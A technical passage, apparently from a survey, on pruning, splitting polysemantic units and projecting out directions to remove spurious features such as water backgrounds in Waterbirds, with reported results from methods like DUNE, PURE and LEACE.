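Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this comes from opposition already present in the intact model, not from a reaction to damage. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later directions that those neurons could influence, 68 responded in proportion to the neurons' signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Weakening the signal therefore weakened the opposition too.

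A unit's direct contribution therefore overstates how much pruning it will change the score. If a unit adds 1 to the score and a later unit subtracts 0.3 in response, deleting the first lowers the score by only 0.7. In the audit by Ahmad and colleagues, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the effect, far less than the 30 percent Rushing and Nanda reported. This is probably because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the vector. Pruning a unit to zero is closer to what Rushing and Nanda did.

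They also put a number on how violent an ablation is. Take two inputs that differ only in the class, with activations a and a′ on some unit. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Fixing the unit at a value v gives a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

which is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the opposite one and 0 for the midpoint. If the two activations are 4.5 and 5.5, mean ablation at 5 gives a dose of 0, but zero ablation gives 10 or −10. Ahmad and colleagues vouch for their proportional rule only between −1 and 1, and found that the response levels off beyond −1. Simple arithmetic about shares is least reliable for zero ablation of units like this one.

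The formula also ignores how often features occur. If a unit in a bird classifier responds to both water and lipstick, losing the lipstick response does no harm, because bird photos rarely contain lipstick. Co-occurrence also affects which units an engineer prunes. In the Waterbirds training set, about 85 percent of the images with water contain a waterbird, compared with less than 2 percent of the images with land. A unit that responds only to the shape of a waterbird's bill will therefore have a much higher average activation on water images, and an engineer who ranks units by that average will prune it as a background unit.

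### Refitting the last layer on what is left

Removing 90 percent of a feature's squared length leaves √0.1, or about 32 percent, of its original length. A new last layer can restore the original reading by using weights about 3.2 times as large. The larger weights also amplify random noise in the activations, so how much of the feature can be recovered depends on how much noise there is.

Suppose water and land images differ by six standard deviations of noise along s, with equal, independent noise on every unit. The best linear readout then identifies the background 99.9 percent of the time when both kinds are equally common. In the 512-unit example, pruning 51 units lowers this to 98.8 percent, pruning 228 lowers it to 83 percent, and pruning 376 lowers it to 62 percent. If the background matches the label in 95 percent of training images, a readout that identifies the background 83 percent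 of the time can still guess the label correctly about 80 percent of the time, so a refit on biased data is likely to use it.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Zheng and colleagues multiplied the activations of the units they had flagged by a constant and then refitted the last layer. With no suppression, worst-group accuracy was 73.0 percent. Scaling the units down to a fifth gave no improvement (71.5 percent), because the refitted layer can undo the scaling with weights five times as large. Only setting them to zero helped, raising worst-group accuracy to 87.3 percent and lowering average accuracy by 3.6 points. Any information about gender left in the unflagged units was therefore not enough to restore the full bias.

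The ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds is less encouraging. Darbinyan and colleagues refitted the classifier on the biased training data after every selection, and worst-group accuracy improved only when they kept about 260 or fewer of the 2,048 units. Removing seven eighths of the layer presumably removed many legitimate features too. Any larger selection probably still encoded enough about the background for the new classifier to use it again.

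Zheng and colleagues also ran the control that refits without pruning, on training data balanced between the classes but not between the backgrounds. Compared with this control, pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 82.7 to 92.2 percent on Waterbirds and from 53.9 to 83.1 percent on CelebA. But *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that refitting alone, with the established method of balancing the groups, raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.86 to 92.55 percent. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that this method works much better on held-out data than on reused training data. On Waterbirds, then, the benefit of pruning was mainly that the engineer didn't have to label the backgrounds.

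Refitting on balanced data leaves information about the background in the activations, where a later refit on biased data can use it. Old readouts are a poor test of whether that information is gone. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) trained text encoders to defeat a classifier that tried to recover a protected attribute. That classifier's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, or chance, but a newly trained classifier did substantially better on the same encodings. A pruned layer should also be tested with a newly trained classifier.

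### Retraining the rest of the network

Earlier layers can rebuild a pruned feature if they are free to change. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, language models they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained each model on the same task.

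They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names the models found. The DistilBERT figures for all names are averages over three runs, and the figures for place names come from a single run.

| DistilBERT | F1, all names | F1, place names |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.941 |
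| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.955 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Pruning the neurons for people's names led to much the same fall and recovery.

Lo and colleagues then examined where in the network the place names were represented. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons most related to them, 22 percent. After retraining, its share was 9 percent, and a middle layer had the largest, 20 percent. These shares are adjusted for the number of neurons that pruning left in each layer. One neuron that had responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze" and "Administrative" came to respond to "Maltese" and, for a time, "Damascus", and after eight epochs "Bronze" was again among its top words. Neurons that came to represent the place names tended to have responded to related words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the link is loose. Retraining had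 made these neurons more polysemantic, so a second round of pruning would do more collateral damage.

It is less clear how far this result applies to spurious features. Recognising place names was part of the retraining task, so the model was rewarded directly for relearning them. Zeroing half of all neurons is also a crude edit, and it destroyed the recognition of every kind of name. In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name half did less damage than pruning a random half: F1 fell from 0.434 to 0.385 in the first case and from 0.443 to 0.219 in the second. Both versions ended above their starting scores after eight epochs, which suggests that the extra training itself helped. The experiment shows that a network can quickly rebuild a useful feature with half its neurons gone. A spurious feature is useful in this sense whenever the retraining data keep the correlation it relies on.

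Later work also found that what a network has lost can return. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a language model lost attention heads when its mechanism for a task was corrupted, but they re-formed within three epochs of retraining on the original data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on unrelated material can bring back erased knowledge, with weight changes that largely reverse the erasure.

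*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) introduced a method for pruning neurons that matter more to unwanted data than to other data, and proposed that such methods are more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) retrained models that had been pruned this way, using a score that rises with how much of the forgotten text a model can still reproduce.

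| Score | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the text | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| After neuron pruning | 0.124 | 0.187 |
| After retraining, average of three kinds | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Some of the text had survived the pruning, and retraining brought back more. On the smaller model, the pruned network recovered less of the text than networks edited by four methods that change weights throughout the network. On the larger model, one of those four methods did better than pruning. In a separate test on knowledge about cyberattacks in a 14-billion-parameter model, retraining on other material restored nothing, but pruning had only lowered accuracy from 58.3 to 51.5 percent.

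Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to classifiers. In a linear layer, the training update to the weight Wᵢⱼ is proportional to xⱼ, the activation of the input it multiplies. If that input is zero throughout the retraining data, the weight does not change, so an edit to it survives. By this argument, a bird classifier pruned of its water units would be fairly safe from relearning the background if it were retrained on photographs without water. If it were retrained on more photographs like the original ones, those inputs would be active and using the background would reduce the training loss, so the classifier could learn it again.

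How much pruning removes also depends on how the network first learned the feature. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines unwanted knowledge to designated parameters from the start, so that deleting those parameters removes most of the knowledge. Relearning it then took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 50 steps for a model edited after ordinary training.

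## How mixed units are in trained networks, and how one can be split

Researchers described polysemantic units in image networks before Elhage and colleagues built their toy models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported a unit that responded about equally strongly to cats' paws and to parts of cars. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues recount this example in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023). Later work has searched for particular features among a network's units and tried to split mixed units.

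### Sparse probing in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used *sparse probes* to search language models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. A sparse probe can use at most k of the units in a layer, while an ordinary probe can use all of them. If a probe with k = 1 predicts the property well, at least one unit tracks it closely. If the probe needs a larger k, the information is probably divided among several units.

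Trying every set of k units would take too long, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept the units whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property. For small k, they then used an exact algorithm to find the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the units with the largest weights, trained again on those, and repeated this until k units were left. They applied the method to the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to more than 100 properties.

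In tests of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", many single neurons in the early layers distinguished a term almost perfectly from either of its words alone. On a wider sample of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three neurons that all responded to "social security" had little else in common, so the sum of their activations separated that phrase from nearly all others. Superposition predicts this pattern. Superposition works well for two-word phrases because only one can end at any given word, so two are never present at once to interfere with each other. Weight statistics suggested much more superposition in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

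The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one property of the whole text, such as being in French or being code in the Go language. Zeroing the French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8 percent and barely affected other text. In the largest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2 percent. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so other neurons in the largest model probably also carry information about French. A pure unit is therefore safe to prune, but pruning it may remove very little of the feature.

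Sparse probes can miss this kind of duplication because they are designed to find the smallest useful set of neurons, and a neuron that repeats what another provides adds nothing to that set. Gurnee and colleagues note that finding all the important neurons requires repeated rounds of pruning and probing. An engineer who prunes only the first set may leave the duplicates in place.

They also found individual neurons that tracked a person's gender, the spurious feature in Bias in Bios. But single neurons tended to track facts about people only in the larger models, so the 70-million-parameter Pythia in Marks and colleagues' experiment may not have a gender neuron.

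A probe may need several neurons even without superposition, because the feature may be a union of narrower ones. For example, "athlete" might be covered by one neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neurons are active together. If only one is active for each athlete, the feature is a union. Pruning it requires removing several units but need not damage anything else. The water backgrounds in Waterbirds, which include both oceans and lakes, could be such a union.

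*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) found much more mixing in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. Its method split three example units into 24, 19 and 24 parts. One of these units responded to web styling and conversational prose, and another to chemistry, biology and software. This is compatible with the finding of dedicated neurons because the two studies looked at different units. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons directly after a nonlinearity, while *DUNE* studied the values that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, where there is no privileged basis.

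### Counting the concepts in a unit

A unit can look less mixed than it is if we examine only the inputs that activate it most, as in the toy networks. Gurnee and colleagues ran one of their phrase neurons over 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. In 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most, it responded to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

A probe can also score highly on a neuron that responds to more than the probe's target. A probe on one neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles made up less than half of the text that activated the neuron. The rest was section titles, which were too rare in the probe's training data to affect the score. Whether this neuron is mixed depends on whether "paper title" and "section title" are one concept or two.

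Automatic methods look for clusters, either among the inputs that activate a unit or among the *upstream contributions*, the amounts that each unit in the previous layer adds to its activation. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses clusters of inputs to score how mixed a unit is. It takes the 100 images that activate the unit most, crops each to the relevant part, and compares the crops using CLIP. It then sorts the crops into two groups and subtracts the average distance within groups from the average distance between them. The sorting produces two groups even for a pure unit, so only the size of this difference is informative, and no particular value marks the point where a unit becomes mixed.

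Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare upstream contributions instead. They call a unit polysemantic if it matters to two classes and its average contributions for those classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. Their main example is a ResNet-50 unit that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47, so it would not have counted as polysemantic at a threshold of 0.45.

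O'Mahony and colleagues describe a unit in Inception V3, another convolutional network, that responds to underwater scenes. Their method finds one concept in this unit at a high distance threshold, but at a lower threshold it separates scuba divers from general underwater scenes such as coral. They found some polysemanticity in most of the units they analysed in the same layer, but that finding also depends on choices like the threshold.

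In one configuration, Bağcı and colleagues split 673 of the 768 units in a layer of DINOv2. Their clustering algorithm sets the number of parts for each unit, but its output depends on the number of inputs and the minimum cluster size. They adjusted these settings to match the sizes of the methods they compared against, so the figure of 673 partly reflects those adjustments. Different measures can also disagree about a single unit. They split one Gemma unit into 24 parts, yet it scored 0.93 on a test of whether a single description predicts when the unit is active.

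An engineer who wants to prune a spurious feature needs to know whether the units that carry it also carry something the task needs, not how many concepts each unit responds to. For example, a unit that responds to both divers and coral causes no difficulty if the aim is to remove everything underwater.

### Sorting the inputs of a mixed unit

If a unit does carry both, an engineer can try to split it. O'Mahony and colleagues start from images, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a layer with 2,048 units:

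1. Take the 100 images that activate the chosen unit most.
2. Record the activations of the whole layer on each image and merge images with similar activations into groups, stopping at a chosen distance. This sets the number of groups.
3. Sort the images again into that number of groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. Discard outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
4. Average the activations within each group and scale the result to length one.

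Each average is a *concept vector*, a direction that generally involves many units. One unit yielded two vectors, one for apples and one for sports. A third group, three images dominated by nets, was too small to keep. Eight people looked at images that scored highly on such vectors. They always picked out the image that did not belong, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97 percent of the time.

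Because the vectors are averages over whole images, they include anything the images in a group have in common. An image generated to maximise the sports vector showed large green areas like playing fields, so the vector may represent the background as much as the sport. Similarly, a vector averaged from waterbird photographs would include the water.

PURE reduces this problem by clustering upstream contributions. For a unit k, it scores each unit i in the previous layer by

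Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the activation of the upstream unit and the derivative is how strongly unit k responds to a small change in it. The assumption is that different concepts reach a unit through different upstream units. Dreyer and colleagues tested this in the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Measured with CLIP, the resulting groups were more distinct than those from clustering activations. One unit responded to vegetation on the horizon. Aeroplanes and boats in some of its images changed the activations of the layer, though they had nothing to do with why the unit was active.

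PURE calls its groups "virtual" neurons because they don't change the network. It assigns a new image to the group its contributions most resemble. An engineer could zero the unit only for images assigned to a "water" group. But each image gets a single group, so for a waterbird on water the engineer would have to keep or zero the entire unit. Dreyer and colleagues leave using their method to correct models for future work.

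### Dividing the incoming weights

An engineer can remove one part of a unit and keep the others only if those parts exist in the network. Hesse and colleagues create them by dividing the unit's incoming weights. For each of two classes, they average each upstream unit's contribution over the images of that class. If an upstream unit contributes much more for one class than for the other, they treat its connection as specific to that class. This divides the weights w into w₁ for the first concept, w₂ for the second and a shared part w₀.

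They then replace the unit with three new ones, whose weights are w₁ + w₀, w₂ + w₀ and w₀. Subtracting the third from the sum of the first two restores the original:

(w₁ + w₀) + (w₂ + w₀) − w₀ = w

They did this for all units that met their definition in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. The two concept units averaged 114 and 125 percent of the original activation on images of their own class, and −9 and −21 percent on images of the other class. The third unit was almost inactive. Deleting one concept unit would therefore have left the response to the other concept slightly too strong, whereas pruning the original unit would have removed that response completely.

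The method handles two concepts at a time and needs class labels to tell them apart. Since most waterbird images in the Waterbirds dataset have a water background, averaging over that class would mix contributions from the bill and the water. An engineer would need separate labels for the background.

DUNE, whose name stands for "disentangling units with no error", needs no labels and can split a unit into any number of parts:

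1. Run images through the network and find the positions in them where the unit is most active. The main DINOv2 experiment used 400,000 positions per unit.
2. At each position, calculate the contribution of every upstream unit j, cⱼ = Wⱼqⱼ, where qⱼ is its activation and Wⱼ is the weight on it. Scale the list of contributions to length one.
3. Cluster the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves stray points out, and average each group.
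4. Create a subunit for each group. If upstream unit j contributes clearly more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets all of Wⱼ. If several groups are clearly ahead, their subunits share it equally. If none are, all the subunits share it.
5. Add the subunits together.

The shares of each weight add up to the original weight, and the same is true of the bias, so the sum equals the original activation for every input.

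Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1 on three upstream units. The first responds to water, the second to a waterbird's bill, and the third equally to both. At full strength, water adds 2 + 1 = 3 to the unit and the bill adds 3 + 1 = 4. If the third weight is split equally, the water subunit has weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the bill subunit has weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. After the water subunit is removed, water still adds 0.5 and the bill adds 3.5, so the unit has lost 83 percent of its response to water and 12.5 percent of its response to the bill. Pruning the whole unit would have removed both responses entirely. The split is imperfect because the third upstream unit is mixed too.

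Bağcı and colleagues tested how well a single concept could predict each unit's activation on new images. In DINOv2, the average correlation was 10.5 percent for the original units and 34.1 percent for the subunits. Splitting the weights at random gave only 13.4 percent, so most of the gain came from the clustering, not from having more units. A correlation of 34 percent is still low, so the subunits are evidently far from perfect detectors of single concepts. In ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, the average correlation rose only from 18.2 to 18.5 percent. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

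### Removing one subunit

If a unit responds to both webbed feet and a spurious feature such as water, an engineer could split the unit, remove the water subunit and keep the other. None of the four papers tests this on a spurious feature. In the closest experiment, Bağcı and colleagues removed objects from image captions.

They tested LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, on 2,955 pairs, each consisting of an image and an object the model had mentioned in its caption. For each pair, they asked the model whether the object was in the image and estimated how much each subunit pushed the answer towards "yes". They then set the subunits with the largest effects to zero and generated a new caption. They also did this with the original units, sometimes setting them below zero to strengthen the edit.

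| Edit | Object gone from caption | Other objects still in caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original units with any "yes" effect, set to zero | 18.9% | 77.7% |
| Same units, set to minus half their maximum | 55.4% | 41.3% |
| Subunits with 40% of the "yes" effect, set to zero | 21.4% | 80.9% |
| Subunits with 80% of the effect, set to zero | 54.1% | 67.0% |
| Subunits with any "yes" effect, set to zero | 69.1% | 56.3% |

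Splitting the units into subunits helped, especially with stronger edits. When about 55 percent of the target objects disappeared from the captions, editing subunits kept 67 percent of the other objects, while editing the original units kept 41 percent. With weak edits, the advantage was about three percentage points.

Both kinds of failure remained. With the most extensive subunit edit, 31 percent of the captions still mentioned the target, and the captions omitted 44 percent of the other objects. In one example, removing a car also removed the windscreen and the intersection from the description, and in another, the description mentioned a bird instead of the dog.

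In this test, Bağcı and colleagues chose the subunits again for every image, whereas pruning a classifier fixes one set for all inputs. A set that works for one photograph of a lake may not work for another.

Correlated features are also hard to separate. The clustering can separate water from bills only if the unit sometimes responds to one without the other, and in Waterbirds most images with either have both. DUNE partly avoids this by clustering positions within images, since the water and the bill are usually in different places. But in a transformer such as DINOv2, each position also takes in information from the others. Because DUNE needs no labels, an engineer could also use other photographs in which water and waterbirds occur together less often.

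### Why splitting does not gather up a spread feature

Splitting addresses the problem of one unit carrying many features, but it does much less when one feature is spread across many units. DUNE splits each unit separately, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different units may represent the same concept. To remove the feature for water, an engineer would have to split every unit that carries it and find the right subunit in each.

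In the earlier 512-unit illustration, perfectly splitting the 228 units that held most of the spread water feature would avoid the damage to unrelated features. But the other 284 units would still hold enough of the water feature for a refitted classifier to use. Splitting those units as well may not work. Water has little influence on each of them, so it may be too rare among the inputs that activate them most to form a cluster.

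Splitting also depends on how well the previous layer separates the features. If the same upstream units supply the water subunit in every unit, removing all the water subunits is the same as cutting those upstream units' connections to the layer. That is almost the same as pruning the upstream units themselves, and it works only if they carry little information about anything else. DINOv2 is a favourable case because the 768 units that DUNE split receive their input from 3,072 neurons that follow a nonlinearity, which gives the upstream layer more room to separate features and a privileged basis.

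Even then, the edit affects only what that one block adds to the residual stream. Any information about water that earlier blocks added bypasses the split units and reaches the classifier unchanged.

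## Removing a direction instead of units

A feature spread over hundreds of units still has a single direction in the layer. An engineer who knows that direction can remove the feature from all the units at once, without choosing which units to prune.

### Projection

Let w be a vector of length one. *Projecting out* w replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Removing a direction w subtracts the component of a layer's activations along w, so that component becomes zero for every input. Pruning a single unit is the special case where w has a 1 for that unit and zeros elsewhere.

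Projecting out a unit direction w removes the share (w·dᵢ)² of the squared length of a feature with direction dᵢ. In the 512-unit illustration, pruning enough units to remove 90 percent of the water feature, which is spread across them, also removed about 45 percent of every unrelated feature. Projecting out the water direction removes all of the water feature, while an unrelated feature with a random direction loses on average 1/512 of its squared length, or about 0.2 percent.

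Fixing the reading at zero resembles zero ablation, but other constants are possible. P-ClArC, the method that *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) starts from, uses the average reading over inputs without the unwanted feature.

### Finding the direction

All this assumes that the engineer knows w, but in practice they have to estimate it from example inputs with and without the feature. One common method is to train a linear probe to detect the feature and use the probe's weights as w. Another is to subtract the average activations on inputs without the feature from the average on inputs with it.

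The two can give very different answers. Suppose unit 1 responds to water and image brightness, and unit 2 responds only to brightness. If a is the amount of water and b is the brightness, which is independent of a, the activations are (a + b, b).

- The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals a, so its weights are (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves (b + a/2, b + a/2). Half the water is now on each unit, and a new probe can find it.
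- The difference of means is (1, 0). Projecting it out leaves (0, b). The water is gone, but so is one of the two copies of brightness.

The term *concept activation vector* (CAV) originally meant the direction given by the weights of a linear classifier that predicts a label from the activations. A newer version, the pattern CAV, comes from predicting the activations from the label. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

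Bareeva and colleagues tested both the pattern CAV and the classifier weights by adding an unwanted feature to images and measuring how the activations of a ResNet-18 changed. For a green box in synthetic pictures of birds, the cosine similarity with the measured change was 0.82 for the pattern CAV and 0.10 for the classifier weights. For light reflections in photographs of skin, the similarities were 0.62 and 0.34. The square of each similarity is roughly the share of the change that a projection would remove. For the box, that is 67 percent with the pattern CAV and 1 percent with the classifier weights, and for the reflections it is 38 percent and 12 percent.

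An engineer who uses probe weights can repeat the process until no probe works. This is called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), and it removes many of the layer's dimensions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used INLP to remove part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for the paper's own method, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

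### LEACE

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation vector. The whitening matrix W transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses this. P keeps only the part of the whitened activations that covaries with the concept, and the formula subtracts that part from h.

For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

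r(h) = h − [v·(h − μ)/(v·Δ)]Δ

Here Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and v = Σ⁻¹Δ gives the weights of the best least-squares probe. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the probe and subtracts it along the difference of means. In the brightness example, the result is (b, b) plus a constant, so LEACE removes the water signal and keeps both copies of brightness.

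Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- The average activations are the same with and without the concept.
- No unit covaries with the concept's label.
- No linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function.

A short argument links the first and the last. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every input were replaced by the average of its group. If the groups have the same average, this replacement makes all inputs identical, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

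Many edits meet these conditions. Of those with the form Ph + b, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

Belrose and colleagues tested how much this matters by erasing part of speech at every layer of several language models. Before erasure, LLaMA 7B had a prediction error of 0.69 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error unchanged, while LEACE raised it to 1.73. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects without whitening first, raised it to 3.24, worse than predicting each word from its frequency alone. Some increase is unavoidable because grammar helps to predict text. But both methods erase the same concept, so the extra increase under SAL seems to come from damage to other information.

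### What the guarantee does not cover

The summary "No linear classifier can recover the concept" slightly overstates the theorem, which concerns average loss and not accuracy. Suppose a reading is always 1 on water images, while on land images it is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. Both averages are 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 still identifies the background correctly 95 percent of the time if the two kinds of image are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their averages are equal.

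Nonlinear layers can recover even more. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes a single direction, but "water" might have one direction for oceans and an orthogonal one for lakes. If the two are equally common, the difference between the water and land means points halfway between them. Projecting it out leaves oceans at about +0.7 and lakes at about −0.7 along one line, with land at 0. Water's average is now also 0, so LEACE's guarantee holds, but two ReLU units in the next layer could still detect all the water. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent all nonlinear recovery of a concept without destroying other information, unless the data-generating process is known in detail.

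The guarantee also applies to the data as a whole, not to each class separately. On the Bias in Bios dataset, Belrose and colleagues measured how much a classifier's accuracy differed between men and women in the same occupation. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered overall accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Refitting the last layer on the edited activations raised overall accuracy to 78.1 percent but also widened the gap to 0.158. This is probably because men and women can have the same average activations overall but different averages within each occupation, and a refitted classifier can use those differences.

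### Three features in two dimensions

Even a perfectly estimated direction causes damage if other features overlap with it, and in superposition some must. Take the triangle from the toy models, with three features at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Projecting out d₁ sets the first coordinate to zero. This removes the first feature and changes the other two to (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). Each of these loses 0.5² = 25 percent of its squared length, and they now point in opposite directions.

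The two remaining features now cancel each other, which is a bigger problem than their lost length. Before the edit, an input with both at full strength gave each a reading of 0.5. After the edit, they point in opposite directions, like the opposite pairs in the toy models, so the same input looks like one with neither feature.

Removing a direction does more damage when five features are arranged in a pentagon. Removing one feature's direction takes about 10 percent of the squared length of each of its two neighbours and 65 percent of that of each of the two features further away. The four remaining features then lie on one line, two on each side of the origin. Features on the same side point in the same direction, so no later layer can distinguish a strong amount of one from a weak amount of the other.

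LEACE cannot avoid this. It determines where the remaining activations end up, but removing one of two dimensions still leaves only one number per input.

In a wide layer, the damage from removing a feature's direction depends on which other features overlap with it. Random overlaps are tiny, and the toy models suggest that large overlaps will mostly involve features that rarely occur together.

### Directions fitted on biased data

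Correlation between the features is a more serious problem for this kind of repair.

Suppose water has direction s and the bird's shape has direction c, at right angles. In the training data, 90 percent of water images show a waterbird, and 10 percent of land images do. The difference of means between water and land images is then

Δ = s + (0.9 − 0.1)c = s + 0.8c

The estimated "water" direction tilts towards the bird feature because water images contain more waterbirds. Projecting it out removes only 61 percent of the water feature's squared length, and also removes 39 percent of the bird feature's. The only reading left in the plane of the two features is −0.62aₛ + 0.78a_c.

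| Image | Reading along c before | Surviving reading |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.16 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0.78 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −0.62 |

On the training data, the surviving reading averages 0.08 for both backgrounds, so the condition for LEACE's guarantee holds. Yet water still lowers the reading by 0.62. A linear probe on similar data will not detect water, although a classifier that uses this reading depends on the background in the opposite direction.

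The common images also become hard to classify. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are now only 0.16 apart, so a little noise will mix them up, while the rare combinations are 1.4 apart.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, found this pattern on Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset with different correlations, erased the background from its last layer, fitted a new linear classifier and tested it on a balanced set. These are average accuracies over five runs, with a training correlation of 90 percent:

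| Edit | Two common groups | Two rare groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 and 92.0 | 77.5 and 72.9 | 72.4 |
| INLP | 71.8 and 79.7 | 89.8 and 92.7 | 71.8 |
| LEACE | 61.1 and 78.6 | 91.1 and 95.4 | 61.1 |

The last column can be lower than any group's average because the worst group varies between runs. LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 points, and the groups that lost accuracy were the ones the unedited network classified best. When the training data had no correlation, worst-group accuracy was between 87.3 and 87.6 percent in all three rows, so the drop came from the correlation rather than from erasure itself.

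The tilt also appears in the green-box experiment. When Bareeva and colleagues computed the pattern CAV from pairs of images that differed only in the box, its similarity to the true change was 0.82. When they used ordinary subsets of the training data, the similarity dropped to 0.56.

If gender and profession are perfectly correlated, as in the biographies that Marks and colleagues used for training, the two labels are identical, so linearly erasing gender on that data also erases profession. No erasure formula can avoid this, and the engineer needs data in which the two labels differ.

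### Holding the label fixed

The tilt disappears if the engineer compares only images with the same label. In the example above, the difference between the water and land averages for waterbirds alone is exactly s. However, the standard training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so their average is noisy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applies the same idea to erasure by requiring a constraint to hold within each class of the task.

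In an early large-scale repair that also worked class by class, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022) looked for spurious features in ImageNet classifiers using each class's principal components instead of single neurons. A principal component is a direction along which activations vary strongly, so it can capture a feature spread over many neurons. Their edit, SpuFix, removes the contribution of components already identified as spurious, without retraining or new labels.

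The evaluation of SpuFix measured how well a class's score separated images of the object from images that showed only its spurious feature, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, SpuFix raised this figure from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered test accuracy by 0.6 percent. Part of that drop is arguably a correction, since the object is out of view in some cropped test images of a "puck" or a "balance beam", and the original network got them right only because of the surroundings. SpuFix changed the accuracy of other ImageNet models, including very large ones, by at most 0.1 percent. However, the ResNet-50's separation score of 0.763 is still well short of 1, so removal was far from complete.

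### Estimating both features together

Later methods also use labels for the legitimate feature. *Joint subspace estimation* (JSE), by Holstege and colleagues, trains two linear probes together, one for the background and one for the bird. It requires their weight vectors to be at right angles, so that neither probe can use the other's direction.

One direction per feature is rarely enough, so JSE uses two nested loops. The inner loop projects out the bird direction it finds and retrains both probes, until no bird direction is left. The background direction from the last round should then be free of bird information. The outer loop projects out that background direction and repeats the process to find the next one. A direction counts as background only if it predicts the background better than a majority guess does, and better than it predicts the bird. INLP checks only the first condition.

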